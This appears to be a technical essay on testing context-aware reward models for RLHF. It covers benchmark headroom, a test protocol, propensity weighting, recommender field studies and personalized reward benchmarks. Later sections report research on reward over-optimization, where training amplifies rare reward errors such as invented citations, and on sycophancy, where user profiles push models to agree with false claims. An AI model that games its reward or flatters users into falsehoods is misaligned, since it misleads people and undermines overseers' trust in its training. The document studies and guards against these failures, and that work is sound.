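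Dividing a model's gain by the headroom shows what share of the possible benefit it achieved. A model with 80% accuracy has gained 25.6 points, or 65% of what was possible. Accuracy clearly above 93.6% would suggest that the label had leaked into the input, as it did in LoRe's code, because a model that can't see the label can't predict a novice's occasional choice of B.

The headroom also depends on how the developer builds the test:

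| Test | Best without context | Best with context | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choices, 60% novices | 54.4% | 93.6% | 39.2 points |
| Individual choices, equal numbers | 54.5% | 94.5% | 40.0 points |
| Reversal pair with each group's majority choice as the label | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0 points |
| Individual choices, but only one prompt in ten divides the groups | – | – | 3.9 points |

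The reversal pair has the most headroom because it replaces people's varying choices with a single correct answer. This makes it the most sensitive test of whether a model can use context, but its result doesn't predict how much context will help in use. In the last row, context makes no difference for nine out of ten prompts. A model that achieves half the possible benefit there gains only two points, which a small test could easily miss.

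A developer therefore needs both reversal pairs, to test whether the model can use context, and a representative sample of real questions, to measure how often context matters. A model that does well on the pairs but gains nothing from context on the sample may be working correctly in an application where situations rarely change the choice.

### An order for the tests

The following protocol starts with the comparisons that take the least work. The first three steps run one trained model that uses context but has no per-user terms, and they change only its input.

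1. **No context.** Withhold the context. On complete reversal pairs, accuracy should be 50%. If it is higher, there is an error in the data or the code.
2. **True context.** Supply the correct context, and divide the gain over step 1 by the headroom.
3. **Another user's context, or a shuffled one.** Keep the format and length of the text but make its content wrong. Accuracy should lose the gain from step 2.
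4. **Shared reward only.** Train a general reward model on the same judgments, without contexts or per-user terms, and tune it as carefully as the context-aware one.
5. **Full model.** Add the per-user terms to the context-aware model. Its lead over step 4 is the total benefit of context and personalization, and its lead over step 2 is the part that comes from the per-user terms.

The novice and expert example shows what to expect from the first three steps. The shuffled contexts keep the proportion of 60% novices but assign people to the groups at random:

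| Input | Model that uses context perfectly | Model that ignores context |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| True group | 93.6% | 54.4% |
| Shuffled group | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| Always the wrong group | 6.4% | 54.4% |

A model that uses context should do worse with the wrong context than with none. Suppose instead that a model scores 55% without context, 62% with the correct context and 61% with shuffled context. Six points of the seven-point gain then have nothing to do with the asker's situation. The model may work better when its input looks like its training data.

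Step 4 can overturn a good result from the first three. If the general model also scores 62%, the context-aware model is no better, even if it clearly responds to its input. The developer should choose all settings on separate validation data and not use the test set until both models are final.

Both models should also be tested on the same cases, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts, only the full model is right on 60 and only the general model is right on 30. The gain is three percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.9 points. If the models were instead tested on separate sets of 1,000 prompts and each was about 70% accurate, the margin would be about ±4.0 points, and the same gain could be due to chance. When the test contains several comparisons per prompt or per user, the developer should calculate the margin by resampling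 whole prompts or whole users, because comparisons from the same prompt or user are not independent.

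## From test accuracy to the behavior of the trained model

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still work poorly in use. Offline tests cover only the judgments people happened to give, and they don't show how a language model will behave when trained on the reward model's scores.

### Judgments missing from the log

People mostly rate items they chose or a system showed them. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two groups of film viewers. One group loves horror and hates romance, the other has the opposite tastes, and both mostly rate films they love. The recorded ratings therefore include few low ones, so testing a recommender on them rarely reveals the error if it suggests horror to romance lovers.

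To measure the effect, they needed a dataset without gaps. They took MovieLens ratings from 944 users, filled in the missing ones by prediction, treated the result as the truth, and revealed only 5% of it. Their simulation was 64 times as likely to reveal a four- or five-star rating as a one-star rating, which roughly matched the mix of ratings in the real data. Two of the recommenders they compared copied the true ratings except for the same number of deliberate mistakes:

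| Mistake | True average error | Average over revealed ratings | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first recommender is about four times worse, but the plain average over the revealed ratings makes it look about 16 times better.

The last column uses inverse propensity weighting. The propensity P is the probability that the log contains a particular user's rating of a particular item. If δ is the recommender's error on that rating and there are N combinations of user and item, the true average error is (1/N) Σ δ over all of them. The weighted estimate uses only the logged ratings but divides each error by its propensity:

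estimate = (1/N) Σ δ/P, summed over the logged ratings.

Each rating has probability P of being in the log and contributes δ/P if it is, so its expected contribution is P × δ/P = δ. The expected total therefore equals the true total. In effect, a rating that had one chance in 100 of appearing represents 100 ratings like it.

The same weights also improve training. Yahoo's song ratings include a set in which users rated ten songs picked at random. On these random songs, weighted training gave a mean squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.891 for ordinary training. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities partly from about 2,700 of the random ratings, so a fairly small random sample can correct a much larger biased log.

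Weighting also works for situations. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 0.8 for novices and 0.5 for experts. If novices supply 90% of the logged judgments, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. If novices are 60% of users, the accuracy in use will be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. To correct the estimate, the developer gives each judgment from a novice a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each judgment from an expert a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4.

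The correction gets less reliable as the log contains fewer experts. These are the figures for a log of 1,000 judgments:

| Experts' judgments in the log | Weight of each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | ±4 points |
| 20 | 20 | ±9 points |
| 4 | 100 | ±20 points |
| 0 | – | No estimate possible |

If the data include only four experts, changing one judgment moves the accuracy estimate by ten points. If they include none, they are consistent with any accuracy from 48%, if the model is always wrong for experts, to 88%, if it is always right for them. Weighting requires every situation to have a propensity (its probability of being logged) above zero, and no formula can recover the missing data for a situation that was never logged.

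Propensities are often uncertain. A system knows them if it decides at random what to show, but has to estimate them if people choose for themselves. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulation, weighting with estimated propensities never did worse than no weighting, but whether a rating appeared depended only on its value, as the estimation method assumed. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) argues that propensities are often impossible to know in practice and that the weighted estimates vary a lot. In a chatbot's log, experts may be more likely to click "thumbs down" when an answer annoys them. Weighting by group corrects the share of experts but not this bias in which answers they rate. A better use of the budget is to ask a random sample of users in each situation for a judgment, with extra requests in rare situations.

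### Live experiments with context-aware recommendations

Testing on even a representative log measures only how well a system predicts judgments. *In CARS We Trust*, by Gorgoglione, Panniello and Tuzhilin, reports an experiment on whether using context changes what people do. For nine weeks, 360 customers of a European comics publisher each received a weekly newsletter recommending ten comics. One group got random recommendations. A second got content-based ones, which match the words in a comic's description to those of comics the customer had rated highly. The third group stated their mood or whether they were buying for themselves or as a gift, then got recommendations from the same content-based algorithm with exact pre-filtering.

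| Group | Customers | Monthly spending per customer, before | During | Comics per month, before | During |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | 180 | €1.95 | €2.50 (+28%) | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Content-based | 90 | €2.03 | €2.38 (+17%) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Random | 90 | €0.91 | €0.94 (+4%) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Spending rose most in the context-aware group, although these customers bought slightly fewer comics, at higher prices. The group's advantage over the content-based group was 20 cents per customer per month. This difference is based on little data, since the three groups together bought only about 220 comics during the experiment. The newsletter had recommended few of these, so any effect on sales was mostly indirect. Customers in the context-aware group also had to think about what they were shopping for, which may have influenced them regardless of what the system recommended.

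In Gorgoglione and colleagues' statistical model, greater accuracy was associated with buying more comics, but not reliably with spending more money. The two personalized systems differed significantly in precision when the researchers averaged it by customer, but not when they averaged it by week. The context-aware recommendations were clearly more varied, but variety alone did not predict purchases.

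Gorgoglione and colleagues propose that accuracy and variety together increase trust, and that trust increases purchases. The correlations fit this explanation, but the comparison between groups does not. On a five-point scale, customers who had received random recommendations agreed most with the statement "I trust the personalized newsletter" (3.47), followed by the context-aware group (3.22) and the content-based group (3.02). The researchers do not claim to have shown that context causes purchases.

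They also describe an earlier live experiment, reported in *The Effect of Context-Aware Recommendations on Customer Purchasing Behavior and Trust* (Gorgoglione and Panniello, 2011), in which customers of an Italian retailer spent more when they received context-aware recommendations. The increase is encouraging, but two studies are too few to show how large an offline gain has to be before customers notice it. A developer can treat better offline accuracy as a reason to run a live test, but not as a prediction of its result.

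### From benchmark accuracy to better responses

For a reward model, the equivalent of a live test is to use it on a language model and judge the responses that result. Ma and colleagues did this with Personalized RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Five people shared the work of rating the chosen responses, written to follow the user's rubric, and the rejected ones, written to avoid it, on a scale from 1 to 5:

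| Quality rated | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the user's rubric | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |
| Factually correct | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevant | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpful and harmless | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |

The rubric accounts for most of the difference, but the rejected responses are also somewhat worse in general. This matters because the main results come from reward models that did not see the user's profile. The best accuracy was 75.94%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. Without the profile, it could only have reached this figure by recognizing the generally better response or by guessing what most people who ask such a question want. Ma and colleagues likewise attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between personal rubrics and general standards. The 75.94% therefore measures how well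 general judgment works on these questions and is little evidence of skill at personalization.

Style also helps predict which response was chosen. A simple classifier that saw only how often each response used 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time. Several reward models did little better, although the classifier had trained on pairs from the benchmark. When Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every response, the reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, so they don't seem to depend on this cue.

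Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models in two ways, with a small language model of half a billion parameters. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to each prompt, here 16, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model itself stays the same. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method for RLHF, instead changes the language model to raise its scores, in many steps of limited size. A larger language model with access to the users' rubrics graded the results from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the three subject areas:

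| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade with best-of-16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original language model) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
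| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final grade is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. Six models in random order would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a language model. They point out that each accuracy is based on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area, which makes the individual accuracies reliable, but the correlation is still based on only six models.

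Most of the mismatch comes from the smallest InternLM2 model, which ranks last on the benchmark, barely above chance, but second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. A developer who used the benchmark to choose among the six models would have picked the best one but rejected the second best.

The difference between the last two columns is more important. Every reward model improved the responses when it only chose among 16 of them, but two of the six reward models made the language model worse than it had been at the start when it trained on their scores. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork model raised the grade on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 but lowered it on society questions from 0.138 to 0.022. Ma and colleagues had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so ordinary training would probably have done less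 damage.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "reward over-optimization" for when the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses eventually falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this effect with best-of-N selection as well as with training.

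A rare reward model error can barely change test accuracy and still have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an invented citation, the reward model scores such responses one point too high, and all other responses score the same. About one preference pair in 500 then contains an invented citation, so the error can lower test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 selection outputs a response with an invented citation whenever one is among the 16, which happens 1.6% of the time. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales. With β = 10, as in the earlier example, a one-point lead makes a response about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others, so 96% of the trained model's responses contain an invented citation.

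*CriticHack* (2026) uses the same formula to predict which errors training will amplify in robots. Its reward model, which judges images, did well overall but badly on one subset of cases, and training amplified those cases. For a context-aware reward model, the weak subset could be the cases that share a particular context. If the reward model overrates invented citations only when the context describes an expert, the error will barely affect accuracy on a test set made up mostly of novices, but training will still reward invented citations whenever an expert asks.

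In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, training lengthened the answers by 86 words on average and added citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers to 141 of these examples went from right to wrong, and only four went from wrong to right. The decline began early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%. The model had hardly drifted from its starting point by then, so a drift penalty might not have prevented the decline.

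Ordinary tests miss such errors partly because they use the wrong responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the reward model scores only responses from the current language model, while benchmarks usually contain responses from other models. This is the problem of missing judgments again, because the responses that matter most at the end of training may have had almost no chance of appearing when people gave their judgments, and no weighting can make up for that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average rewards also misses errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most, so it compares the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of a better reference reward every 300 training steps.

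Recommenders also influence the data they learn from, but the feedback works differently. A recommender shows items that it scores highly, people rate what they see, and the system trains on those ratings. If it overrates a film, many people see it and their low ratings tend to correct the mistake quickly, but hardly anyone sees a film it underrates, so that mistake can last indefinitely. Clicks are less effective at correcting overestimates, because people can click only on items they see, so a mediocre item in a prominent position can keep looking popular.

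A language model can write millions of responses while training against a fixed reward model without a person reading any of them. The reward model's overestimates therefore go uncorrected, whereas disappointed viewers can reveal a recommender's, and training steers the language model toward them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language model that kept exploiting one overrated pattern until training collapsed. The paper's remedy is to let the reward model adapt during training, using information from inside the language model.

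A developer can restore the missing correction by collecting human judgments on the trained model's newest responses and using them to update the reward model. The process then works more like a recommender and, like one, gets no feedback on options it has stopped offering. Once the language model stops giving experts technical answers, nobody judges such answers, and the reward model can't learn that it underrated them. The developer should therefore keep some variety in the responses people judge and collect judgments separately in each situation.

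### When context about the user leads to agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes answers less accurate. It is a particular danger for context-aware systems, because a description of the user often shows what the user would like to hear. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that personal information can bias a model toward answers that suit the user but are false.

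*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message contained a claim, and a language model graded whether the response accepted a claim that needed correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Another user's profile changed it very little, and a long unrelated conversation about science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. So the increase came from the match between the profile and the user, not simply from a longer input.

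The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It shrank when about 32,000 tokens (word pieces) of conversation separated the profile from the message.

Real users' histories can have larger effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 students and had a model summarize each student's history in a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, all of which were cases where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

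| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the fifth model, Llama 4 Scout, the memory profile did not significantly change sycophancy, but the full conversations raised it by 25 points. Unrelated conversations with no information about the user raised it too, by 15 points, so not all of the increase came from personal information.

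The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, while the full conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the information. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by telling the model what to personalize, such as the level of detail, instead of asking it to personalize in general.

Both studies tested models that write responses. A reward model built on a similar language model may have the same tendency, and training would then amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed one way this could happen. They selected 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. A language model wrote a rubric for each value without being told about sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is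 factually wrong".

They trained a small language model on each rubric, and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After ten training steps, the first group's rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points higher on average. After 1,000 steps, it was 3.0 points higher on average, and it was higher for all 20 values. With 20 values picked at random, it was higher for some and lower for others. The danger therefore comes from particular rubrics, and a developer can look for it by checking each one for criteria that reward agreement.

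Human judgments contribute less to the problem than one might expect. In Community Alignment, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8% of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%, and much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But for false claims about morals or relationships, votes in Chatbot Arena favored agreement by 23 points, while those in Community Alignment went against it by 2 points. Developers who train on such votes should check these cases separately.

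### Checking that facts stay fixed

A context-aware reward model should change its preference between a plain and a technical explanation when the user changes, but not its preference between a true answer and a false one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for chatbot memory: what a system remembers about a user's tastes can help it recommend something, but should have no bearing on its answer to a question of fact. For questions whose answer should not depend on the user's beliefs or attributes, *PersistBench* (2026) formally defines a response as a failure if stored information about those beliefs or attributes inappropriately influences it.

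The same idea gives a test for reward models. Let A be a correct response, B a false one of similar style and length, and c and c′ two contexts that differ only in something irrelevant to the facts, such as the user's political views. As before, D(c) is A's lead over B in context c. D must at least stay positive in both contexts, but this is not enough, and ordinary accuracy measures no more than this.

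Suppose the reward model scores the true answer, A, 0.5 points above the false answer, B, without context, and 0.1 points above it when the profile shows that the user believes B. It ranks the two correctly in both cases. But if β is 10 and the language model initially gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives B 0.7% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second.

The size of the change therefore matters as well as its sign. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(βD). If the starting odds are the same in both contexts, the trained odds differ by a factor of e^(β|D(c) − D(c′)|). To keep that factor below k, the reward model must satisfy

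|D(c) − D(c′)| ≤ (log k) / β.

With β = 10 and k = 2, the lead may change by at most 0.07 points.

A correct answer must also score higher than a false one when its style suits the user less. Suppose a response's score is the sum of an accuracy score and a style score. In the example of novices and experts, the right style adds 4.6 points for an expert. A false technical answer would then score higher than a correct plain one unless the penalty for the false claim is more than 4.6 points. In general, the penalty must be larger than the largest difference style can make to the score in any context.

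For safety judgments, A is a response that refuses or safely redirects a dangerous request, and B is one that complies. The irrelevant contexts could include flattery, a claim of urgency or an unverified claim to be a doctor. A verified profession may justify a different answer, just as a user's country can change the correct legal advice and pregnancy can change the correct medical advice. Subject experts should therefore decide which facts are irrelevant to each prompt before anyone runs the test.

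The check then has four steps:

1. For each prompt, write a correct and a false response in each style, and score them without context.
2. Add one irrelevant fact at a time, including a profile showing that the user believes the false answer. Add an unrelated profile of the same length as a control.
3. Record every change of sign and the largest change in the lead. Report the worst context as well as the average.
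4. Run the same model on preference reversal pairs. A model that ignores all context passes the first three steps perfectly, so the check is informative only for a model that responds to context when it should.

A reward model that passes the test on prepared responses can still produce a language model that isn't truthful. If the reward model makes no mistakes on 500 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and in the earlier example, invented citations came to dominate the model's responses during training from a starting rate of 0.1%. The developer should therefore repeat the check during training, using the language model's latest responses to the same factual questions under different user profiles. If the answers become less accurate for users who hold a false belief while the reward keeps rising, the developer should stop training and collect human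 judgments on those answers.
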